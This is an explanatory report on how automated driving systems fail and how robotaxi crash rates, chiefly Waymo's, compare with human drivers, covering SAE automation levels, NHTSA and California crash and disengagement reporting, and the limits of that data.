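# New failure modes in self-driving vehicles, and how to compare their safety with human driving

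## What does a self-driving system do, and which human errors does it remove?

A self-driving vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that can drive it on the road without human supervision. Several companies have used such systems to run robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

A robotaxi has no driver who could be drunk, asleep or busy with a phone. But on the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Alphabet's Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then drove past it while the bus's stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident, which did not involve a crash.

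### One driving decision, step by step

SAE International, an engineering association, defines the standard terms for automated driving in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It calls the work of driving the "dynamic driving task". This covers steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning maneuvers, and signaling to other road users, but not choosing the destination.

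In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car is moving down a street with a large object in its lane.

First the car has to sense the object. Most robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Scientific American's *Redefining "Safety" for Self-Driving Cars*, a researcher's essay from the technology's early years, cameras need enough light, lidar does not work in fog, radar is imprecise, and satellite positioning needs a clear view of the sky. Software merges the signals into one model of the car's surroundings.

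The software then classifies the object, for example as a rock, a dog or a bag. Developers train this step on labeled examples, so it is least reliable on objects that look unlike anything in the training data. The next step, predicting what the object will do, depends on the label, because a dog may move but a rock will stay where it is. In traffic, the software also predicts whether an oncoming car will turn or a person at the curb will step out.

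The software then plans by comparing possible paths and speeds, such as braking, changing lanes or driving over the object, and ranking them by priorities its developers set. Finally, it acts on the plan through the steering, brakes and motor. The cycle repeats many times a second. A mistake in an early step affects the later ones, so the car can follow a plan that suits what the software detected but not what is on the road.

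In SAE's example, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A person in a remote center looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the system to go on. This is remote assistance, because the worker only advises and the software keeps driving. If the worker steered or braked, SAE would call it remote driving. The advice can be wrong, as it was in Austin.

Some problems, such as a computer failure, leave the car unable to continue. The system must then reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. The car may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane.

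### Who is driving?

Much public confusion about self-driving cars comes from mixing up systems that replace the driver and systems that assist the driver. SAE sorts them into six levels according to the role each leaves to the person.

| Level | SAE's name | Who does the driving | Who takes over when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person | The person |
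| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, with help on steering or on speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial automation | The person, who supervises while the system controls both steering and speed | The person |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system, under set conditions | The person, when the system requests it |
| 4 | High automation | The system, under set conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

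The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, a person is driving, even if the car is steering and controlling its speed. The term "driver assistance" commonly covers both Levels 1 and 2. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road at all times, and SAE still counts a person who stops watching as the driver, though a negligent one. At Level 3, the person may look away but has to take over within several seconds of a request. At Level 4, nobody in the car needs to do anything, so a robotaxi can run empty.

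The SAE level applies to the feature in use at that moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 on the next street. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation in SAE's scheme because it acts only for a moment.

The "set conditions" in the table are the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times in which the system may drive. SAE gives the example of a vehicle that runs only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Real robotaxi domains are far larger but still limited. A licensed human driver has almost no such limits, and any comparison between the two has to account for this difference.

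Totals that combine different levels of automation without distinguishing them are misleading. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, linked at least 25 US deaths to "automotive AI", a term she used for both driver assistance and driverless cars. That total supports a case for regulating the software, but it cannot show how safe a robotaxi is.

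### The human errors that go away

Crashes on US roads killed 39,254 people in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles driven, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). NHTSA's figures for the main driver errors indicate the harm that driverless cars could prevent.

| Factor in the crash | Deaths in 2024 | Share of all deaths | Effect of replacing that driver with an ADS |
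|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol-impaired driver | 11,904 | 30% | Disappears |
| Speeding | 11,288 | 29% | Shrinks, by an amount that depends on the programmed speed |
| Distracted driver | 3,208 | 8.2% | Disappears, though the software can still fail to notice things |
| Drowsy driver | 644 | 1.6% | Disappears |

The shares for alcohol and speeding can't be added together, because about a third of the 9,078 alcohol-impaired drivers of passenger vehicles in fatal crashes were also speeding. Counting each person once, roughly 32 percent of all passenger-vehicle drivers in fatal crashes were impaired, speeding or both. NHTSA also warns in *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) that its figures show only that an impaired driver was involved in the crash, not that alcohol caused it.

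The distraction figure, by contrast, is too low, because it comes from police reports and some states' forms have no box for distraction. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) compares the agency's own count with an estimate from a study that observed people in ordinary driving. By that estimate, distraction was involved in 29 percent of all crashes in 2019 and in 10,546 deaths, about three times the number of deaths that police reports show in any recent year. NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* also reports a rise in the share of drivers seen handling a device, from 2.2 percent in 2015 to 4.5 percent in 2024.

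An ADS removes these errors only when it replaces the person who would have made them. Nearly three quarters of those who die in alcohol-impaired crashes are the impaired drivers or their passengers. A robotaxi may well prevent such a death by taking someone home from a bar at midnight, but it prevents very few by replacing a sober commuter at noon, and a drunk driver can still run into it. A Level 2 system removes none of these errors outright, because the person supervising it can still be drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

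### Why 94 percent of crashes will not disappear

Advocates of automation often quote a much larger number, claiming that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. The figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), which does not support the claim.

Between 2005 and 2007, NHTSA investigators went to crash scenes and gathered data on 5,470 crashes, which they weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash they normally chose one "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events that led to the crash. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes. NHTSA wrote in its fact sheet on the data that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault.

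If a driver takes an unlit bend in the rain a little too fast, oversteers and crashes, the survey records the oversteering as the critical reason. It doesn't count the missing streetlight or the sharp bend, although fixing either might have prevented the crash. The survey probably undercounts vehicle faults as well, because investigators inspected cars mainly from the outside. One witness before the Maine legislature nonetheless cited the 94 percent figure as an argument against vehicle safety inspections, although the survey was poorly suited to answer that question.

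Drivers make several kinds of error, and a machine can make some of them too. NHTSA classed 41 percent of driver errors as failures of recognition, such as inattention, and 33 percent as bad decisions, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap. Another 11 percent were poor control of the car, and 7 percent were "non-performance", mostly falling asleep.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, used more than 5,000 cases from the same survey to estimate which crashes would be prevented if every vehicle drove itself, perceived the road perfectly and never became incapacitated. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) attributes 23 percent of the crashes to perception errors alone and another 10 percent to incapacitation, including from drink, drugs and sleep. The other two thirds might still happen unless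 developers also programmed the cars to predict, decide and maneuver better than people do.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, objected that 72 percent of the crashes were avoidable once speeding and traffic violations counted too, as the technology site Fudzilla reported. Both sides used the same study and differed mainly over how the cars would behave. IIHS asked what would happen if cars took the same risks as people, while the consortium assumed that they would obey the law. The consortium's assumption is more realistic for a robotaxi, whose operator sets the speed, so one third looks too low as an estimate of avoidable crashes. But 72 percent is an upper limit, because it assumes that the sensors and software work every time.

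Both estimates also count only the crashes an ADS would avoid, not the ones it would add. As a hypothetical example, if people have 100 crashes over some distance, and an ADS avoids 60 of these but causes 15 of its own, it has 55 crashes, a reduction of 45% rather than 60%. Studies of human crashes cannot measure these added crashes, because people do not make the errors that cause them.

### Failure modes and error distributions

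A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, defined by its mechanism rather than its outcome alone. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why the mechanism matters.

In December 2025 the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release that led some cars, after stopping for a bus, to classify themselves as obstructing it and drive on. This is a failure mode, but SAE's term "system failure" would not cover it, because that term means a malfunction and no sensor had broken. Every affected car had the fix by mid-November, before the recall. The Austin car in January, by contrast, passed its bus because a remote worker had wrongly answered "No" when the system asked whether this was a school bus with active signals. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, passed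 the same bus during that stop.

The same outcome therefore has at least three causes, and each needs a different fix. A software patch won't prevent a remote worker's mistake, and fixing both problems won't affect the other drivers. In November 2026, as reports of passed school buses continued, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) and International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

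Every driver, human or machine, fails in some ways more often than others. A driver's error distribution is how its failures are spread over types, situations, severities and victims, while its error rate is the total number of failures over a given distance. For example, two hypothetical drivers who each crash 20 times in ten million miles have the same error rate but could have different error distributions.

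| What happened | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the car ahead while looking away | 8 | 1 |
| Left the road at night, drunk or asleep | 5 | 0 |
| Misjudged a gap while turning | 5 | 3 |
| Braked for nothing, and the car behind ran into it | 0 | 10 |
| Hit an unusual object after misreading it | 0 | 4 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The two drivers have the same crash rate. Driver A is more likely to kill someone, because leaving the road at night tends to be worse than being hit from behind, and the dead would mostly be A and A's passengers. Driver B's crashes are probably milder, but half of them involve people who happened to be in the vehicle behind. If B is a fleet that shares one piece of software, the four misread objects may all be of the same kind. One update could then prevent all four crashes, or a bad update could increase them to forty. Engineers can't update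 A's bad habits in this way, but those habits also don't spread to other drivers.

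## What do the public crash and disengagement records show, and what do they leave out?

Researchers estimating the error distribution of a real robotaxi fleet depend on records that companies and government agencies publish. The United States has six main kinds. Regulators did not design any of them to compare one driver with another, and each misses some failures.

| Record | Who writes it | What triggers it | What it contains | What it cannot show |
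|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash report | Companies that NHTSA names | A crash with the automation in use, above a set level of harm | Vehicle, place, month, road, speed, injuries, narrative | Crashes per mile; failures without a crash |
| California collision report | Holders of a state permit | Since April 2026, the same crashes as the federal report | Much the same as the federal report | Anything outside California |
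| California disengagement report (ended 2026) | Holders of a testing permit | A test driver taking over because of a failure or safety concern | Test miles, place, conditions, cause | Commercial service; which company is safer |
| Defect investigation | NHTSA | Signs of a safety defect in crash reports, complaints or other information | Suspected defect, vehicles covered, known incidents | Whether the defect is real, until the case closes |
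| Recall report | The manufacturer | Its decision that a safety defect exists | Vehicles affected, defect, history, remedy | How often the failure happens |
| NTSB investigation | The NTSB | The board's own choice of case | Detailed reconstruction of one event | How common such events are |

### Crash reports to the federal government

The federal crash reports come from the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA issued in June 2021 and served on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order applies only to the manufacturers and operators on NHTSA's list, so car owners, dealers and city governments do not file reports under it.

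The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It covers any crash in which the automation was in use at any point from 30 seconds before impact to the end of the crash, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system switched off just before it. It also defines a crash broadly. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide with each other, the operator has to report the crash even though the robotaxi touched neither car.

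How fast a company must report depends on the harm and on the level of automation:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
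| Property damage above $1,000 only | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, but only if the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or object, or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns of the crash, whether from the car's own data, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must file a report even if it doubts the account.

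These thresholds date from the amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025. Before then, companies had 24 hours to report serious crashes, and there was no damage threshold for minor crashes of automated vehicles. The amendment also ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and it lets one company file for a crash that involves several companies. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the basic structure survived but some duties became much lighter. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) objected that the amendment dropped some reports and did little about companies that underreport.

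The damage threshold matters for the study of failure modes because it removes some kinds of crash from the records and keeps others. If a robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag and the car behind taps its bumper, causing $600 of damage, the operator no longer has to report the crash. The operator would still have to report it if the robotaxi had tapped the car in front and caused the same damage.

The threshold can therefore change the mix of crash types in the data even when the driving stays the same. For example, a fleet might have 100 crashes a year, and in 60 of them another car hits the robotaxi from behind. If 30 of those 60 cause less than $1,000 of damage, the operator now reports 70 crashes, and the share of rear impacts falls from 60 percent to 43 percent. Comparisons of crash types before and after June 2025 need to account for this.

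The order's third amendment runs until April 2028, and NHTSA still described it as current in a 2026 paperwork filing. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists a planned NHTSA rule on how to assess automated driving, with metrics to predict and track safety outcomes.

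### Missing miles and redacted narratives

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page offers the reports as downloadable files and lists many cautions about the data. The most serious is that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. If one operator reports 50 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 10 over 2 million, the second crashes five times as often per mile, but the crash counts alone make the first look worse.

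Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the automation version, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the crash narrative. These fields best explain how a failure arose. If the narrative is withheld, a rear impact after a false alarm looks the same as one at a red light, and outsiders cannot tell whether ten similar crashes followed one software update unless they know the version.

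The quality of reporting also varies with the equipment in the car. Robotaxis record a lot of data and send it to the operator. Some Level 2 cars send little, and their makers may never hear of a crash unless the owner complains. A maker whose cars send more data can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars crash just as often. Some companies have also filed Level 2 crashes as ADS crashes, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the errors.

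Researchers have to clean the crash files before they can use them. For *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) started with 2,703 rows and 137 fields, covering reports up to July 2024. They merged overlapping fields, removed duplicates, dropped fields that were more than half empty and filled the gaps in the remaining numerical fields with the most common value. This left 2,380 crashes and 31 fields. Most of the crashes happened in daylight and clear weather, with the automated vehicle going straight ahead, and most caused minor injuries or none.

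The finding that airbags had usually deployed is due in large part to the reporting rule, because an airbag deployment is one of the events that make a Level 2 crash reportable. Filling gaps in the data with the most common value also skews the results, because it makes the crashes look more alike than they were.

### What 5,328 disengagements showed

California's disengagement reports recorded problems that test drivers caught before they led to a crash. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with testing permits to report each year how far they had driven and when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The last annual release, the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), covers the year to November 2025. It leaves out simulation, private roads, testing in other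 states and all driving under commercial deployment permits.

Researchers have studied the early reports in the most detail. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, analyzed 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents involving 144 vehicles that drove 1,116,605 miles between September 2014 and November 2016. Many of the reports were scanned pages, and their formats varied by company. The researchers converted them to text, then built a dictionary of phrases such as "software module froze" to assign each disengagement a cause.

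One study of early test cars attributed 64 percent of disengagements to the machine-learning parts of the system. Perception failures, such as missing a traffic light or a lane marking, accounted for about 44 percent of all disengagements, and planning and control failures for about 20 percent. Roughly another third came from ordinary computer trouble, such as crashed software, overloaded processors and faulty sensors.

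The exact percentages deserve less trust. The breakdown by cause leaves out Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, which together filed nearly two thirds of all disengagements, and the researchers excluded Tesla's because almost none had a usable cause. The 64 percent figure appears to rest on four companies that together filed 1,431 disengagements. It also depends on the researchers' decision to count undetected construction zones, cyclists and bad weather as perception faults. Waymo had attributed some of these events to other road users, logging them as "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user".

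Disengagement reports are useful mainly as a catalog of things that go wrong. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used California's reports this way to make a first classification of the causes of disengagements.

### Why disengagements per mile measure safety badly

It is tempting to divide the miles by the disengagements and rank the companies. The totals that Banerjee and colleagues collected give these results:

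| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Who or what ended the automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (then Google) | 1,060,200 | 464 | 2,285 | Half the car, half the driver |
| Volkswagen | 14,946 | 260 | 57 | Always the car |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 135 | 41 | 54% the car, 46% the driver |
| GM Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 35 | All filed as planned tests |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 1,360 | 1.8 | 47% the car, 53% the driver |
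| Bosch | 1,918 | 2,067 | 0.9 | All filed as planned tests |

Waymo's system was probably the best of these, but the table cannot show by how much. Companies had to report disengagements that involved a technology failure or the safe operation of the car, and each company interpreted those criteria for itself. Volkswagen reported no cases of a driver taking over out of caution, so either its drivers never did so in almost 15,000 miles or the company did not count those takeovers. Bosch and GM Cruise reported every disengagement as part of a planned test, although the researchers believed that only the tests were planned and that the disengagements arose naturally.

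The companies also chose their own roads. A developer can improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban streets in dry weather, and its figure may get worse after its system improves because it has moved on to harder streets. Few of the early reports gave enough detail about road and weather to correct for this.

Companies also risked little by reporting few disengagements, and a low number made for good publicity. The DMV could not easily check the numbers, and Banerjee and colleagues wrote that they had no way to estimate how much companies underreported. Volkswagen once reported that a test driver had taken nearly four hours to react to a disengagement. The researchers suspected a mistake but could not confirm it. Careful testing could make a company look worse, because an early takeover counted as a disengagement even if no danger had developed.

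The number of disengagements per crash varies widely between companies. Waymo had one accident for every 18 disengagements, GM Cruise one for every 20, and Nissan one for every 135. Nissan's figure is uncertain because it rests on a single accident, but the gap is too wide to treat disengagements as a stand-in for crashes.

Developers made some of these complaints themselves, arguing that the reports were not a relevant or accurate way to measure technical progress, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020). They had an interest in saying so, but the criticism was correct.

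### What replaced the disengagement report

California has now abolished it. New rules took effect on April 28, 2026, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the reports that companies must file instead:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
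|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System failures in which a person took over | Yes | No | Level 3 vehicles |
| Immobilizations, in which a driverless vehicle gets stuck and needs a person to intervene | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Companies began the monthly testing reports in August 2026, and the first quarterly reports on deployed vehicles were due by the end of September, so the new series is only a few months old. Under the new rules, robotaxi companies must still meet the separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

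The mileage reports are the biggest improvement because they make it possible to calculate crashes per mile. The collision reports now follow the federal order. They cover every type of permit but use the federal damage threshold, whereas California previously required reports of any crash.

The hard-braking report could help reveal phantom braking. It is required when a vehicle slows by at least 3 meters per second, or about 7 miles an hour, while braking at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. This braking is about half the acceleration of gravity, hard enough to alarm a passenger. But the rule applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more, so it misses many city streets, and it does not cover commercial service. It also does not distinguish a stop for a shadow from a stop for a child.

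The new system-failure report is narrower than the old disengagement report, covering only a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a test driver takes over because the system misjudged a cyclist even though its sensors and software were working, the company may conclude that it doesn't have to report the event. The old reports were a poor basis for calculating rates, but they included descriptions of such cases, which researchers may now lose.

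### Failures that leave no crash record

The robotaxi that passed a school bus in Austin hit nothing, so the crash-reporting order did not apply, and California's reports did not cover it because the car was in Texas. The evidence about Waymo and school buses came instead from the company's recall filing, the NTSB's preliminary report and a later NHTSA query.

A recall report is the manufacturer's own account of how a failure happens. US law requires the manufacturer to file one within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, and the report must describe the defect, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. It doesn't show how often the failure happens. The figure in Waymo's school bus recall, for example, was the number of vehicles that carried the software, not the number that passed a bus. A manufacturer can also file the report after it has fixed the defect,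 as Waymo did in that case.

NHTSA can open a defect investigation before anybody knows what caused the crashes. In September 2026 it opened one into openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their own cars, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The investigators didn't need a crash rate to see that the five crashes resembled one another. Opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect, and NHTSA closes some investigations without a recall.

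NHTSA can also act on events in which nothing was hit. In July 2026 its head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything doesn't produce a crash report, though it may do more harm than one that dents a bumper.

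The NTSB investigates single events in the most depth. It can find out what a remote worker saw and answered, as it did in Austin, and it can investigate even when there was no crash. But it takes few cases and cannot order a recall. Its preliminary reports give the facts, and the cause comes in a final report that often takes more than a year.

Police notices of traffic violations should fill part of the gap in California. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a notice to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review. The notices will cover illegal turns and violations involving red lights and school buses, whether or not anyone was hurt. The number of notices will also depend on how many officers are watching, so a rise could mean worse driving or more policing.

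### Are compliance data being mistaken for evaluation?

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often treat regulatory reporting data as if it were designed to compare systems. The paper describes several mismatches. The recorded event may not reflect the ability in question, as when disengagements are used to judge safety. The record may omit the miles driven, which are needed to turn a count into a rate. The system may have driven on easier roads than the ones the claim covers. And the company that runs the cars may control both the evidence and the comparison.

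They propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the claim and every condition the data must meet to support it. The evaluator would specify the outcome, the miles, the roads, how the data arose and the standard of comparison before turning to the numbers.

The paper has no new data and does not measure how common the mistake is, but examples are easy to find. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* based its conclusion on disengagement reports. Palit and colleagues called their picture of crashes "nationally representative", although NHTSA warns against assuming that the crash reports represent all crashes.

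Lin and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and colleagues as evidence that companies reported in different ways. The study also ranked the companies and concluded that human drivers were 15 to 4,000 times less likely per mile to have an accident than the test cars.

Both ends of this range are unreliable. The low end, 15 for Nissan, seems to be a misplaced decimal point, since the study's own figures for Nissan give about 153. The researchers derived the high end, 4,000 for GM Cruise, from the median disengagement rate of individual cars. GM Cruise's 14 accidents in 10,015 miles give a ratio of about 700.

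The comparison with human drivers has a deeper flaw, because the two figures count different things. The human figure of one accident per 500,000 miles covered only highways and freeways, as the researchers acknowledged in a footnote. Companies had to report any contact involving their test cars on any road, and more than 80 percent of the test cars' collisions happened at a relative speed below 10 miles an hour. An evaluation contract would have exposed the mismatch before anyone calculated a ratio.

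Lin and colleagues' argument is weaker if it implies that compliance and evaluation are entirely separate. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV's rules for commercial permits, requires most applicants to test for at least 50,000 miles and then submit their mileage, collisions, hard-braking events, and system failures or immobilizations. They must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The state collects these data partly to evaluate the applicant's system. Lin and colleagues' claim still holds for comparisons between systems, which is all they apply it to.

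Whether the records are sufficient also depends on the question. One well-documented recall is enough to prove that a failure mode exists. Estimating the share of each crash type requires companies to report every type equally well, which the damage threshold prevents, but it doesn't require mileage. Calculating a crash rate requires both complete reports and mileage.

Researchers can fix some of these problems, as IIHS did when it cleaned the federal crash data for its own analysis. But the mileage data usually has to come from the operator, which has a stake in the result. Lin and colleagues would not exclude operators, because nobody else has the data. They ask that operators publish their definitions and methods, and that independent researchers repeat the analysis where they can.

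## How do crash rates compare with those of human drivers, overall and by crash type?

Waymo is the only US robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, which is the figure needed to turn a crash count into a crash rate. It reports 271.3 million of these rider-only miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring automated vehicles, gives the total as 170.7 million in December 2025, so more than a third of the miles were driven in 2026.

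The company compares its crashes with a human benchmark, the number of crashes human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
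| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

Waymo publishes the rates and percentages, and the crash counts in the table follow from them, give or take one or two.

The 95 percent figure is based on about three crashes. By the usual calculation for small counts, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Even an 85 percent reduction would be a very large improvement.

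Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful one. At the national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would die over the distance Waymo has covered, so one or two fatal crashes would greatly change the result. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes highways and country roads.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

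Waymo's researchers start from state records of police-reported crashes and state estimates of how far people drive. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles in the counties where the robotaxis run, on the types of road the service mainly uses. This leaves out freeways, where Waymo now drives but has not yet driven far enough for a comparison.

Crash rates also vary within a county, and a ride-hailing fleet goes where its customers are. The researchers therefore weight each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. For example, human drivers might have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown, for an average of 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. If that fleet had one crash per million miles, it would be 79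 percent below the weighted benchmark, but only 64 percent below the unweighted one.

NHTSA estimates that the police never learn of 32 percent of injury crashes, so 68 recorded crashes represent about 100 real ones. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be 74 percent instead of 82. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates of airbag or serious-injury crashes, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported. This probably makes human drivers look slightly safer in those two comparisons than they are.

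The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, or half a crash per 100 miles, but each driver was in a crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as bad compared with the rate of half a crash per 100 miles. The difference is almost as large in the national data. Police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

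Police do not list vehicles that made no contact in a crash, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact. For example, if a robotaxi brakes and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the crash is not counted. The human benchmark also omits such crashes. This omission would distort the comparison only if robotaxis provoke more of these crashes than human drivers do, and neither set of figures can show whether they do.

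The benchmark does not adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the states publish mileage only as an annual average. If robotaxis do more of their driving late at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and the published figures understate Waymo's advantage. If they do less, the figures overstate it.

Finally, the benchmark covers every human driver in the area, including those who are drunk or asleep, so a robotaxi could beat it and still do worse than a careful person. Waymo says it uses this benchmark to measure how its cars affect traffic as it is now. The company has also compared its system with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but only in reconstructed conflicts, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

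The method has produced similar results at very different mileages. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found that, over the first 7.1 million rider-only miles, Waymo had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes of any kind. Waymo's mileage has since grown 38-fold, but the reduction in injury crashes has changed by only about two percentage points.

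### How IIHS reduced 736 crashes to 159

The researchers on all of these papers worked for Waymo or with it. In July 2026, IIHS, the insurers' safety research group, published an outside check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It dealt with unreported crashes in the opposite way from Waymo. It left the human figures unadjusted and counted only the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

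The researchers began with federal crash reports filed from 2021 to 2024 by Waymo, Zoox, Cruise (the robotaxi company that General Motors closed in December 2024) and other companies. They removed hundreds of duplicate records, then dropped incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or no real crash took place. The second step eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes and left 736.

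Many of the 736 crashes were trivial. Under the rules of the time, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot had to be reported as a crash. The researchers read the narratives and used the impact, the damage and any injuries to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

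According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22 percent of the crashes, or 159, met this test. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. A person was supervising the car in 25 of the Waymo crashes, so the other 64 counted toward the driverless rate.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period, and human drivers drove about 222 billion miles in the same places. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 percent lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. Waymo itself reports an 82 percent lower rate of injury crashes, using a different method and five times the mileage. Its rate of crashes involving no other vehicle was 85 percent lower.

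The IIHS method has errors in both directions. People often fail to report crashes they should, mostly to protect their insurance premiums, and IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes go unreported. Yet the researchers counted every robotaxi crash that a reasonable person would have reported, which makes Waymo look worse than it is.

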